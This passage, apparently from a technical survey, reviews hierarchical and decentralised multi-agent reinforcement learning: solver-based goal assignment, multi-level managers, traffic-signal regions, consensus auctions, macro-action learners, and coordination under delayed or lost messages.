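| COMA | 35.4% | 14% |

Integer programming is an exact method that searches for the best joint choice under a set of constraints. Here it used global information to find the best movement of all the cameras for the current step. It still covered 18 points less than HiT-MAC, probably because it did not plan ahead. A camera can turn only 5 degrees per step, so turning towards a distant target may gain nothing until several steps later. HiT-MAC's higher coverage required about three and a half times as much camera movement.

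The other three baselines are CTDE methods without a goal level. SQDDPG and COMA learned mostly to keep the cameras still and wait for targets to move into view. No baseline let each camera pick its own targets, so HiT-MAC's lead could come from having goals at all rather than from choosing them centrally.

Without the pair-by-pair critic, HiT-MAC did about as well as a coordinator that picked targets at random. Replacing attention with a recurrent network did less harm, making learning slower and less stable, though some runs still reached a high score. For this task, at least, a central controller with one team score needed help to learn which of its decisions were good.

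Xu and colleagues' trained coordinator worked with two to six cameras and three to seven targets without retraining. As targets were added, its score fell more slowly than that of integer programming. Xu and colleagues leave scaling to more than 100 cameras as an open problem and suggest adding more levels of hierarchy.

### Leaving the final choice to a solver

If the value of an assignment is the sum of separate scores for each agent–goal pair, and each agent takes a different goal, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without searching every combination. Its running time grows with the cube of the team's size. For 24 workers and 24 targets, that means on the order of 24³ = 13,824 basic steps instead of 6 × 10²³ comparisons. A learned network can supply the scores, and the algorithm can then compute the assignment.

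A sum of pair scores cannot represent some sets of rewards, such as those in the crate game from the previous section. Whatever the pair scores are, the totals for "both lift" and "neither lifts" must add up to the same number as the totals for the two choices in which only one robot lifts. The true rewards add up to 8 + 0 = 8 in the first case and −12 − 12 = −24 in the second. A solver that works with pair scores would therefore need some other way to learn that lifting is worthwhile only when both robots do it.

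*HM3D-M3* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search buildings for several objects, includes a goal assigner of this type called HiGA. A network takes as input the map, the agents' positions and a heat map of where each object is likely to be, then scores every agent–goal pair. The Hungarian algorithm turns the scores into an assignment. Because the network processes all these inputs together, the score for one pair can depend on where the other agents are, but not on which goals they will be assigned.

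HiGA learns by imitating an assigner that is given the objects' true positions and minimises the time until the last one is found. HiGA computes a new assignment only when an agent finds a goal, runs out of work or detects a new candidate. Surplus agents explore, and any agent that passes an unassigned goal still claims it.

Scores can also come from the agents' own value estimates. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each agent a task in the form of a small state machine and trains policies for many tasks. It uses the learned values to rank the possible assignments of tasks to agents, and choosing assignments this way raised the team's success rate. But the method searches through every assignment. Five agents with different tasks have 120 possible assignments and 12 have about 479 million, and the paper acknowledges that the search could become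 intractable for large teams.

The largest of these systems combines learned scores with an efficient solver. *Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Satellite Assignment Problems* (Holder, Jaques and Mesbahi, 2024) considers satellites whose best assignment now depends on where it will leave them later. A solver that optimises only the current assignment handles such problems badly, as integer programming did with the cameras. The method first learns the value of each assignment from the behaviour of a simple greedy solver, then improves these estimates through further experience. A distributed algorithm uses the values to find the best assignment, so the satellites do not need a central computer. The method significantly outperformed earlier ones in realistic scenarios with hundreds of satellites and tasks.

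*Optimization without Future Compromises?* (2025) divides the work in a similar way. A learned high level provides the long-term guidance that an existing decentralised coordination algorithm lacks. The algorithm, which already handles large populations with little computation, still makes the detailed joint choice.

Solvers still need a good score for each pairing of worker and job, and a mixed team has to learn these scores from experience. With 24 different workers and 22 kinds of job, there are 528 pairs to assess. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) addresses this problem with IHA-MARL, an algorithm that trains agents on separate subtasks and reassigns them as their abilities become clear. Each subtask has a contract that specifies what its agents may assume about the rest of the team and what they must deliver,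 so that the separately trained parts together give a guarantee for the whole team.

The central choice grows in the same way for teams of language-model agents, which have no obvious table of scores. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that the largest industrial systems can have hundreds of agents, with new ones joining during a task. It found no published method for training a dispatcher at that scale.

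## Several managers and local coordination

When one manager has too many workers, a designer can divide them among several managers, or remove the managers and let agents agree on goals with nearby teammates. In either case, whoever picks a goal may know only part of the situation, so the result depends on how the team shares information.

### Counting messages

With one manager, each of n agents reports its observations and receives a goal, which takes 2n messages. If every agent sends its information to every other agent, the team sends n(n − 1) messages. If each agent communicates only with d neighbours, one round takes about nd messages, but information travels only one link per round.

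The table assumes a square grid in which each agent communicates with the agents directly beside it. The sub-manager row assumes four sub-managers for 16 agents and ten for 100.

| Design | Messages | 16 agents | 100 agents | Delay before information reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 2n | 32 | 200 | 2 messages in a row |
| One manager and m sub-managers | 2(n + m) | 40 | 220 | 4 messages in a row |
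| Everyone to everyone | n(n − 1) | 240 | 9,900 | 1 message |
| Neighbours, one round | about nd | 48 | 360 | Reaches neighbours only |
| Neighbours, until information crosses the grid | about nd per round | 288 | 6,480 | 6 or 18 rounds |

Communicating only with neighbours saves messages only if the agents stop early. If they continue until information has crossed a grid of 16 agents, they send more messages than if every agent had communicated with every other. But no agent sends or receives more than four messages per round, whereas a single manager of 100 agents handles all 200 messages. These counts assume a separate message for each link. If one radio broadcast reaches every teammate, full exchange among n agents takes only n transmissions.

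### Three levels in HiMPo

HiMPo's simplest version has one manager, but Marzi and colleagues also designed it for deeper hierarchies. They tested a three-level hierarchy on the exploration task mentioned earlier, in which the first visit to each cell of the map earns a reward and the most valuable cells cluster around three peaks. The map has four quadrants, each with its own sub-manager, and one top manager oversees all four sub-managers. The managers are software, not extra robots. Each robot is assigned to the sub-manager of the quadrant it is in, so its sub-manager changes when it enters another quadrant.

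At every step, robots within observation range of one another exchange messages. Every five steps, each sub-manager combines its robots' information, exchanges messages with the other sub-managers and sends each of its robots a goal. Every ten steps, the top manager sends each sub-manager a goal, which becomes an input to its choices. Each goal is a vector of 64 numbers. An empty quadrant still gets a goal, in case a robot enters it.

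With seven robots, a full update takes 34 messages, compared with 14 for a single manager, not counting messages between robots. The 34 consist of 7 reports to the sub-managers, 12 messages among the sub-managers, 4 reports to the top manager, 4 goals to the sub-managers and 7 goals to the robots. At this size, the extra level is therefore worthwhile only if it produces better goals.

Each level learns from a different reward:

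- top manager, for a goal to one sub-manager: the average reward that the sub-manager's robots earn over the next ten steps
- sub-manager, for a goal to one robot: the top manager's advantage ÷ 2, plus the robot's own earnings over the next five steps
- robot, at each step: the sub-manager's advantage for that robot's goal ÷ 5

Suppose a sub-manager has robots A and B, which earn 6 and 2 over ten steps, an average of 4. The top manager expected 20 in future reward when it sent its goal, and 18 after the ten steps. Ignoring the discount, the top manager's advantage is 4 + 18 − 20 = 2. This is split equally over the sub-manager's two rounds, so the sub-manager receives 1 in each.

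In the first round, A earned 5 and B earned nothing, so the sub-manager's rewards for their two goals are 1 + 5 = 6 and 1 + 0 = 1. If its estimate for A falls from 15 to 12, its advantage is 6 + 12 − 15 = 3, and A receives 0.6 per step. If its estimate for B falls from 10 to 8, the advantage is 1 + 8 − 10 = −1, and B receives −0.2 per step. B's reward is negative even though the group as a whole did better than expected, because the sub-manager's reward for each goal includes that robot's own earnings.

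When a robot crosses from one sub-manager's region into another's, the top manager still credits the robot's rewards to the sub-manager it had when the goal was issued. But the robot's own reward uses the new sub-manager's estimate of its future rewards. This makes sense only if the sub-managers have the same objective, so Marzi and colleagues limit the three-level version to cooperative tasks.

### What the proofs guarantee

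The theorem about HiMPo's worker rewards, described earlier, has counterparts for the sub-managers and the top manager. The main step in the proofs is a cancellation. Over a whole episode, again without the discount, the top manager's advantages add up to

(r₁ + V₂ − V₁) + (r₂ + V₃ − V₂) + … = r₁ + r₂ + … − V₁

Here r₁ is the reward during the first goal and V₁ is the estimate when the manager sends that goal. Every later estimate cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. The old policies determine V₁, so a change in behaviour can raise the total advantage only by raising the total reward. The same argument applies to the sub-managers and robots.

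The proof for the top manager requires interchangeable agents with the same expected return, so that a group's average return can stand for any member's. The proofs of the other two theorems weight rewards within one goal equally. The experiments come close to this, because their discount factor of 0.99 gives the last step of a five-step goal 96% of the first step's weight.

Even if the levels took turns learning, as the theorems assume, the team could settle on a poor plan that neither the manager nor the sub-managers could improve alone, like the two robots at their worse posts in the earlier coverage example. The proofs also evaluate each episode as if the robots kept their initial groups, although regrouping made the extra level useful.

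### When an extra level helps

The table shows average returns on the exploration task over six runs.

| Version of HiMPo | 3 robots | 5 robots | 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels, robots change sub-manager as they move | 66 | 102 | 121 |
| Three levels, groups fixed at the start | 51 | 80 | 82 |
| One manager | 59 | 78 | 96 |

With seven robots, the full version earned 26% more than a single manager. With fixed groups, the extra level of management did not improve results, probably because each sub-manager's robots soon scattered across the map.

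HiMPo's lead over its baselines also grew with team size. The baselines included IPPO and MAPPO, two flat PPO methods, and GPPO, in which neighbouring agents exchange messages. Marzi and colleagues also tested GPPO with fixed communication patterns, such as a ring, a line or a star with one agent at the centre. These patterns often made GPPO perform worse, and connecting every agent to every other could make training unstable. HiMPo with one manager also beat the baselines on the harder versions of the resource-gathering task described earlier. On the hardest version, all the baselines learned to consume resources for themselves instead of delivering them.

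The result was different in StarCraft battles of six units against five, where IPPO and MAPPO won most often. HiMPo, again with one manager, did best among the message-passing methods. Marzi and colleagues note that they had not tuned the settings for this game and that the units could already observe their teammates. They also point to the difficulty of credit assignment when every unit receives the same reward. The result weakens the case for HiMPo in teams with a shared reward.

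TAG suggests that adding levels can also help by giving each manager fewer options. In some of the teams that Paolo and colleagues trained, each manager picks one joint signal for all its subordinates. If each subordinate can receive five signals, a manager of four agents has 5⁴ = 625 options. Adding two middle managers leaves every manager with two subordinates and 5² = 25 options. But fewer options cannot fully explain why the deeper teams did better, because three-level teams whose managers had a separate output for each subordinate also improved.

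Adding levels does not necessarily reduce how much information the top manager receives. In most TAG teams, a middle manager joins its subordinates' observations and passes them on, so the top manager still receives all of them. When Paolo and colleagues compressed each report to eight numbers, the team did much better on a balancing task but worse at covering an area. The compression had learned to reproduce the observations rather than to keep the information that mattered for the task.

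### Regional managers for traffic lights

Traffic control has no obvious single manager, because a city has many intersections and most cars affect only a few of them. In FMA2C (2020), an agent at each intersection chooses which lights are green, and each region has a manager. According to *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), each manager observes the traffic entering and leaving its region and chooses a direction of flow to favour. Each intersection's agent also receives its neighbours' observations and recent action probabilities.

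Congestion can cross the borders of fixed regions. If one manager favours east–west traffic and the manager of a neighbouring region favours north–south, cars may queue at the border between them. To address this, *Feudal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Network Partition for Traffic Signal Control* (Ma and Wu, 2022) introduces AFMRL, which redraws the regions as traffic changes, searching for borders that little traffic crosses.

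The search starts from a score that divides the traffic crossing a border by the total traffic at each region's intersections, counting a road once for each intersection it meets, then adds the results. Lower scores are better. For example, if four intersections in a row have traffic of 1, 9 and 1 on the three roads between them, a border across the middle road scores 9/11 + 9/11 = 1.64, while a border across the first road scores 1/1 + 1/21 = 1.05. During training, a learned estimate of how well each division will work gradually replaces this score.

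Within a region, the manager sets a favoured direction. Each intersection's reward is minus the length of its queues, plus a bonus for serving that direction, so unlike an FMH worker, it still receives part of the task's reward. The table shows average travel times in seconds in simulated road networks. MA2C and PressLight have no managers. MA2C shares information between neighbouring intersections, and PressLight rewards each intersection for balancing its queues with its neighbours' queues.

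| Method | Artificial grid (16 intersections) | Jinan (12) | Hangzhou (16) | Manhattan (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA2C | 421 | 329 | 341 | 352 |
| PressLight | 262 | 309 | 336 | 231 |
| FMA2C, fixed regions | 265 | 303 | 335 | 248 |
| AFMRL, regions by search | 229 | 279 | 318 | 180 |

FMA2C adds regional managers to MA2C, which reduced travel times by 2% to 37%. But it did no better overall than PressLight, so fixed regional managers were not clearly better than a good local reward. AFMRL had the shortest travel times everywhere, 22% shorter than PressLight's in Manhattan. It trains its managers together, using a QMIX-style mixer, which may account for part of its lead over FMA2C. In a separate test on the artificial grid that varied only how the regions were drawn, fixed regions did worst and the search did almost as well as trying every division.

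This flexibility brings back a central step, because the search for regions needs traffic data from the whole network, even though local agents pick the lights and regional managers pick the directions. For Manhattan's 48 intersections, reports and goals within the regions take 96 messages per update, as many as with one city-wide manager. Managers may exchange more messages with each other, and redrawing the regions takes another 48 reports if the search runs in a separate place. The search took 8.9 seconds on a network of that size, compared with 42 seconds for trying every possible division into regions.

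### Bids that pass between neighbours

Robots can also divide up goals without a manager by holding an auction among themselves. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the standard method, the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA). Each robot greedily builds a list of tasks and bids on each one using its own scores. It then exchanges bids with its neighbours, and all the robots settle them by the same rule, in which the highest bidder keeps a contested task and the others drop it and bid again.

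Suppose seven robots stand in a line, and each hears only the robots beside it. Robots 1 and 7 bid 8 and 9 for the same target. Robot 6 hears the bid of 9 after one round, but robot 1 hears it only after six. Until then, robot 1 keeps driving towards a target that robot 7 has won. If the robots talk once per step and choose new goals every five steps, they can choose new goals before robot 1 learns that it was outbid.

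One round on this line takes 12 messages, so settling the conflict takes 72. A manager would need 14 and a full exchange 42. Robot 1 may then switch to a target that robot 3 wants and start another conflict, so the number of rounds can grow with the number of tasks multiplied by the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two robots farthest apart. A learned policy that uses a fixed number of rounds may never detect such a conflict. GPPO uses two, so an agent's choice does not depend on what agents more than two links away observe at that step.

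Movement also changes the communication links. Bakiri, Dubut and Mover (2026), in *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic*, point out that if agent A sends a message to B and B later sends one to C, information can flow from A to C but not necessarily back. They developed a formal language for limiting the length and duration of such chains, then checked whether simulated CBBA teams stayed within those limits. The check runs centrally on recorded data, so it can reveal a broken chain but does not repair it.

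Agents can save messages by negotiating only when something important changes, just as COPA's coach and SyncPlan's detector limit instructions from above to such moments. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aznar, Pujol and Díez, 2026) applies this to CBBA in a simulated rescue mission. A robot starts a negotiation when the value of a task changes greatly or a high-priority task is in dispute. It also negotiates after a waiting period, which grows when the robot loses few tasks and shrinks when it loses many.

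The team completed about as many tasks as teams that communicated much more, often with a tenth of the network traffic. However, the arena was 64 metres across and the radios reached 57 metres, so most robots could hear one another directly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that robots can negotiate less often, but weak evidence about coordination through long chains of neighbours.

Delays matter less when the agents need a common goal rather than different ones. *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (2026) trains drones to gather in one place. Each drone uses the relative positions of two neighbours to choose a target, and a separate controller flies it there. Communication per drone stays constant as the swarm grows, and a swarm of n drones sends 2n messages per round, the same as with one manager.

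But agreement may take longer in a larger swarm. If drones in a ring simply averaged their positions with those of their two neighbours, the disagreement that fades most slowly would take about five rounds to halve with ten drones and about 530 with 100. The drones would not duplicate work while they were reaching agreement.

### Negotiating in pairs

*Federated Control with Hierarchical Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2017) keeps a central controller but lets pairs of agents settle the details. The agents make a schedule with eight time slots. Each has a private list of available slots, and they must choose times in a given order. For example, a train service, a cinema and a restaurant could coordinate one evening's bookings without sharing their full calendars. The reward is 1 for a valid schedule and 0 otherwise.

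The controller selects a window of slots for two agents, who exchange proposals once and then each choose a time. If their choices fit their calendars, the window and the required order, the controller moves on to the next pair. Otherwise it tries another window. It allows at most ten pair negotiations in total.

The controller prevents a conflict that a pair cannot detect. If six agents need slots and the first two choose 1 and 7, their choice is valid for the pair but leaves only slot 8 for the other four. Narrow windows keep early pairs' choices close together, and the controller can widen a window if the pair finds no valid times in it.

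Kumar and colleagues compared this system with agents that received the average of everyone else's proposals and with a controller that directed one agent at a time. With two agents, all three methods learned the task. With four, paired negotiation did best and the single-agent controller did worst. With six, only paired negotiation earned any reward.

Pairing helps because each agent has to fit its choice to only one other agent at a time. The benefit does not come mainly from sending fewer messages. Each negotiation takes about six messages: two windows from the controller, two proposals and two reports of the result. Ten negotiations would take about 60, while one full exchange among six agents takes 30.

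The experiments were small and preliminary, with five training runs per setting. The controller also did not learn which agents should communicate, because the task supplied the order and a fixed rule turned it into pairs. In a warehouse or a city, where the next conflict could involve any two agents, the system would have to learn that too.

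## Agents that finish at different times, and messages that arrive late or not at all

Robots rarely finish their goals at the same time. One may drop off a tool nearby while another crosses the building, so a team needs a rule for when to choose new goals. Suppose robots A, B and C repeatedly pursue goals that last 3, 5 and 10 steps respectively. If they all wait for the slowest to finish before starting new goals, A is idle for 7 of every 10 steps and B for 5. Idle time takes up 12 of every 30 agent-steps, or 40%.

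Tang and colleagues call this arrangement synchronous. In an asynchronous team, each robot gets a new goal as soon as its old one ends. The table compares the rules over 30 steps, which is 90 agent-steps.

| Rule | Idle agent-steps | Times a controller must act | Goals chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wait for the slowest, then a controller chooses | 36 | 3 | 9 |
| A controller chooses whenever anyone finishes | 0 | 14 | 19 |
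| Each robot chooses for itself when it finishes | 0 | 0 | 19 |

The controller acts 14 times instead of 19 because robots sometimes finish together, as A and B do after step 15. At ten of those 14 times, only one robot is free, so the controller has no combinations of goals to compare. But it needs contact with the team about every two steps instead of every ten, and each choice has to fit around goals that other robots are still pursuing.

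A controller could also end every agent's goal whenever one agent finishes. In this example, only A would complete its goals, unless the controller kept giving B and C the same goals again.

### Macro-actions

The standard model of an asynchronous team is the macro-action Dec-POMDP, or MacDec-POMDP, which Amato, Konidaris and Kaelbling introduced in 2014. It keeps every part of the Dec-POMDP and gives each agent a set of macro-actions, which are actions that last several steps. A macro-action consists of

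- an initiation set, the histories in which the agent may start it
- a low-level policy, which picks the action at each step
- a termination function, the probability at each step that it ends.

In a simulated warehouse, the macro-action Get-Tool sends a mobile robot to a spot beside a robot arm, where it waits until it receives a tool or 10 steps have passed. A macro-action therefore combines a goal with a way of pursuing it, and its duration depends on what happens while it runs.

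An agent gets a new high-level observation only when its own macro-action ends. After 30 steps in the example, A's high-level history has ten entries and C's has three. The team still tries to maximise its shared reward over ordinary time steps, and the learning signal for one agent's choice is an advantage like HiMPo's, except that its length varies from one goal to the next:

advantage = r + γ^τ V(h′) − V(h)

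Here τ is the number of steps the macro-action took, r is the discounted team reward during those steps, and h and h′ are the histories before and after it.

### Three learners with the same macro-actions

*Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Tan and Amato, 2022) presents three main learners built on this model. All three choose from the same handwritten macro-actions, so comparing them is close to a direct test of who should pick the goals.

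| Learner | Who chooses at run time | What the critic receives in training | When an update takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac-IAC | Each agent, from its own history | That agent's history | When that agent finishes |
| Mac-CAC | One controller, from everyone's histories | Everyone's histories | When any agent finishes |
| Mac-IAICC | Each agent, from its own history | Everyone's histories or the true state, with a separate critic per agent | When that agent finishes |

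Mac-CAC updates whenever any agent finishes its macro-action because there may never be a moment when all agents are free. The controller picks new macro-actions for the free agents and leaves the others running. Its estimates of future reward must also account for the agents that are still busy. Suppose A has finished while B is still fetching a tool. The best plan for the pair might be worth 10 points if B could drop its task and help A, but only 6 if B has to finish. A learner that uses 10 overestimates the value of the current situation. *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Hoffman and Amato, 2020) corrected this by searching only over the choices of free agents.

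Mac-IAICC needs a separate critic for each agent because a shared critic evaluates agents inaccurately while they are still working. Xiao, Tan and Amato show this with Naive Mac-IACC, a simpler design in which one central critic closes a record whenever any agent finishes. In the first ten steps of the example, robots finish at steps 3, 5, 6, 9 and 10, so the record that closes when C's goal ends at step 10 covers only that step.

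Suppose C's work earned the team 6 points at step 4. The critic expected 8 points of future reward when C set out, and 5 after step 9 and again after step 10. Ignoring the discount, the advantage over the whole goal is 6 + 5 − 8 = 3, so C should choose this goal more often. The one-step record gives 0 + 5 − 5 = 0, so C learns nothing from a good choice. The signal also changes with when A and B happen to finish, which adds noise.

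Separate critics still leave some distortion, because C's opening observation appears in five joint records in a row while C is busy. According to *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025), Hong and colleagues later encoded each agent's history separately to keep such duplicates out of the central critic.

### Where the controller won and where it got stuck

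Xiao and colleagues tested the learners on three tasks, with 20 training runs per method. In box pushing, two robots earn 300 points for moving a big box together or 20 for a small box that one robot can move alone. Pushing the big box alone loses 10 points. Each robot sees only the cell in front of it. In a version of Overcooked, three agents must work out how to make a salad. In the warehouse, an arm finds tools and two or three mobile robots carry them to people, who need each tool by a certain time. Xiao and colleagues report learning curves without final scores, so the table gives rankings.

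| Task | Mac-IAC (independent) | Mac-CAC (controller) | Mac-IAICC (local choice, central critics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | Settled for small boxes | Near the optimum | Stayed close to the controller as the grid grew |
| Overcooked | Solved the open kitchen well | Learned more slowly than Mac-IAC | Best in the kitchen with a dividing wall |
| Warehouse, five layouts | Generally the weakest | Learned fastest at first, then got stuck in all five | Best, sharing the lead with Naive Mac-IACC in the smallest layout |

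The controller clearly beat independent agents in box pushing, where two robots must commit to the same risky plan. An independent robot cannot tell whether a penalty came from its own push or its teammate's, so it learns to avoid the big box. Mac-IAICC mostly overcame this problem in training, and it uses no controller at run time.

In the other two tasks the controller had at least as much information as the separate agents, so its weaker results must come from difficulty in learning. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the joint problem. With 15 macro-actions each, three Overcooked agents have 15³ = 3,375 possible combinations, and the controller also has to learn from everyone's history at once. When only one agent is free, the controller has fewer options to choose from, but it still has to learn from the full joint history.

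The naive critic performed comparably in small worlds but failed in larger ones, where macro-actions take longer and end at more varied times. In one large warehouse, it did worse than independent learning.

The policies from Mac-IAICC also worked on a real robot arm and two wheeled robots. The arm passed each tool to whichever robot arrived first and went back to searching when no robot was waiting.

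Other groups have found different rankings. *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Marchesini and colleagues, 2026) reports average returns for Mac-IAC of 290 in box pushing, 152 in Overcooked and 474 in the warehouse, using its own variants of the tasks. Robots can reach 290 only by pushing the big box, so independent robots can learn to push it. *Asynchronous Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which proposes a rival method, found that Mac-IAICC learned slowly on a simple Overcooked map and failed to converge on two harder ones. The ranking of the three learners seems to depend on the task version and the tuning.

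### Basketball defenders out of step

Tang and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous goal changes in the basketball drill described earlier. In the synchronous version, all three defenders change goals together. In the asynchronous version, a defender may choose a new goal as soon as it reaches the attacker it is running to or loses its position in front of the attacker it is marking.

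| Method | Blocked shots, synchronous | Blocked shots, asynchronous | Missed shots, synchronous | Missed shots, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-IL | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| h-Comm | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| h-IL with ACER | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| h-Comm with ACER | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Choosing goals at separate times lowered the block rate by 0.03 for independent defenders (h-IL) and 0.04 for defenders that exchange hidden states (h-Comm). Any one drop of that size could be chance, but all eight rates fell. Tang and colleagues suspect non-stationarity, since teammates may now change plans while a defender is still pursuing its own goal. With ACER, defenders that exchanged hidden states no longer blocked more shots than independent ones.

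Asynchronous choice could help little in this drill. A defender that has reached its attacker keeps marking, so nobody stands idle, and a pass is a natural moment for everyone to reconsider their goals. It could save much more waiting in a warehouse where some trips are short and others long.

The mixing network in h-Qmix could not be used because it needs all agents' goals to start and end together. If one agent's goal runs from step 0 to step 9 while its teammate changes goals at step 5, there is no single record to mix. Tang and colleagues suggest splitting the longer goal into two records at step 5. *ToMacVF* (2025) instead extends the condition that such mixing relies on to cover macro-actions and their timing. The extended condition covers strictly more value functions than the condition for macro-actions alone.

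Many designs still synchronise all agents' decisions. In *CHMAS* (2026), the upper level makes decisions every T steps and keeps them fixed in between. It also learns more slowly than the lower level, so that the lower-level policies can adapt before the strategy changes again.

### When a new instruction cuts a goal short

A controller that reacts quickly may need to replace a goal before it ends. Lin and colleagues studied this with human instructions such as "get me tool 2", which arrive at random times and stop every macro-action in progress. Each instruction also changes the reward, as a feudal manager's goal does.

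Interruptions can corrupt what the agents learn. Suppose two robots are about to push the big box home, and their situation is worth 280 points. A person then tells them to go to the small boxes, and under that instruction the same situation is worth only 20. An ordinary update credits their earlier choice with 20, although the choice was good. Lin and colleagues' method, MAVIC, replaces the 20 with the 280 that the robots would have expected without the interruption.

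The table compares MAVIC with the uncorrected version. Returns come from episodes without instructions.

| Task | Return, MAVIC | Return, uncorrected | Instructions followed, MAVIC | Instructions followed, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 288 | 271 | 99% | 5% |
| Overcooked | 122 | 4 | 99% | 93% |
| Warehouse | 439 | 359 | 93% | 92% |

Without MAVIC's correction, agents either ignored instructions or acted as if they had been instructed when they had not. In Overcooked, they learned to avoid a cutting board that some instructions forbid, so they never made the salad. Agents trained with MAVIC avoided both failures, but their Overcooked return was still below the 152 achieved by agents trained without instructions.

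In a separate warehouse test, Lin and colleagues removed the new instruction's value without restoring the old one's. These agents did as well as MAVIC's without interruptions, but with interruptions they completed only 4.4% of episodes, compared with 96.9% for MAVIC's. A team that learns under a controller that often changes its instructions may therefore need this kind of correction as well as a good controller.

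### How old a goal becomes

Interruptions require a working communication link. If goals are updated every T steps, a goal is between 0 and T − 1 steps old, with an average age of (T − 1)/2 steps. COPA's strategies last four steps, so they are 1.5 steps old on average. A transmission delay of d steps adds d steps to the average age.

Lost messages add more. If each update fails to arrive with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent keeps its last goal, the average age is

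(T − 1)/2 + Tp/(1 − p)

The last term is the average number of updates lost in a row, p/(1 − p), times the T steps that each one costs.

| Steps between updates | No loss | 20% lost | 40% lost | 60% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 37.0 | 57.8 | 99.5 |

Goals that last longer require fewer messages, but each lost message then affects an agent's behaviour for longer. How much an outdated goal harms performance depends on the task. "Go to the north shelf" may stay correct for a hundred steps, while "block the player on the left" may be wrong after five.

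Losing part of a plan can be worse than losing all of it. If a controller swaps two robots' targets and only one message arrives, both robots head for the same target. If neither message arrives, both targets stay covered. COPA's rule for sending fewer messages carries the same risk of a partial update. If each message has an independent 20% chance of being lost, both messages fail 4% of the time, but exactly one fails 32% of the time. In a team of ten, all the messages in a new plan arrive only 11% of the time.

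### Experiments with lost messages

The closest test of this problem is in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026), which splits up to 100 simulated robots into four fixed groups. Each group has a coordinator that knows where its own robots are and receives the positions and last moves of the other groups' robots. At each step, the coordinator picks a signal from a short list, and a second policy turns the signal into moves for the whole group. The robots' destinations are fixed in advance.

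Sun and colleagues dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the messages between groups in both training and testing. When a message is missing, a recurrent network estimates its content from earlier messages. Other groups' information reaches the learned policy only through the short list, which limits the effect of a bad estimate. With eight signals, for example, a bad estimate could change at most three bits of what the policy receives.

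At every message loss rate tested, teams of 40 and 60 robots reached more of their destinations than teams using IC3Net, a method in which agents learn when to communicate. The results do not show how much message loss lowered performance, since Sun and colleagues report no runs without loss or without the estimator. Messages within a group never fail in this design, so a robot never loses contact with its coordinator.

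A safety filter also checks each group's moves against every position that a neighbouring group's robots could reach next. If it finds no safe alternative within its search limit, the whole group waits. Sun and colleagues observed no collisions when 20% of messages were lost. However, the proof of safety assumes that the filter has correct positions, and it has to use estimates when a message is lost.

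Other experiments cut communication between agents of equal rank. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains agents that plan several moves ahead and revise the plan as messages arrive. When messages stop, an agent continues with its earlier plan and can adjust it using what it sees. In teams of four, performance fell smoothly as the share of steps without messages grew, until at 95% only one agent completed the task.

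Agents that lose contact can also simulate one another's positions and actions from a plan they all agreed on beforehand, as in *Planning Not to Talk* (2022). The paper also searches for plans in which each agent's behaviour depends less on the others'. This dependence, measured by total correlation, fell to about a fifth of that of an ordinary plan, and performance then stayed constant even with no communication. While the links work, such a plan cannot earn more reward than the best closely coordinated one, so the designer may be giving up some reward for reliability.

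Training agents with missing messages helps them cope with failed links, up to a point. *Message-Dropout* (2019) removes messages at random during training and replaces each missing message with zeros. In a pursuit game, when half of the links failed, agents trained this way still did better than agents that never communicate. When all the links failed, the agents that never communicate did better.

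### Losing the controller

There is little direct evidence on the effect of losing a goal-setter. None of these experiments switches off a trained controller, or delays or corrupts the goals it sends. COPA's score fell below that of a handwritten rule when its coach sent messages on only 4% of steps, but the coach skipped the messages that would have changed least. Random failures would remove important messages as often as unimportant ones.

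For corrupted goals, the closest result comes from Lin and colleagues, whose agents nearly always responded to impossible instructions, such as "fly", with the same macro-action. A fixed response like this could serve as a fallback for unreadable messages, but the agents had not learned it for that purpose, and Lin and colleagues treat it as a sign of training on too few instructions.

How much losing the controller reduces performance depends partly on what information only the controller has. An FMH listener needs messages to find its target. In *CHMAS*, only the upper level can access the environment's state. A warehouse worker that sees its teammates and its orders could continue without the controller, though probably with more collisions and duplicated trips.

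Agents also have to notice when a message is lost. Under COPA's rule for reducing communication, the coach sends nothing while a player's strategy is still good enough, so the player cannot distinguish a failed coach from one with nothing new to send. A short regular signal from the coach would solve this, but it would add back some of the messages the rule saves.

Some training methods already produce a possible substitute for the central choice. HCPO's agents learn to make the central conductor's choice from their own observations. *Learning Multi-Robot Decentralized Macro-Action-Based Policies via a Centralized Q-Net* (Xiao, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) trains a central value network together with a local one for each robot. When a local network learns the value of a macro-action, the central network picks the robot's next macro-action and the local network estimates its value. In simulation,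 the local policies performed nearly as well as the central one.

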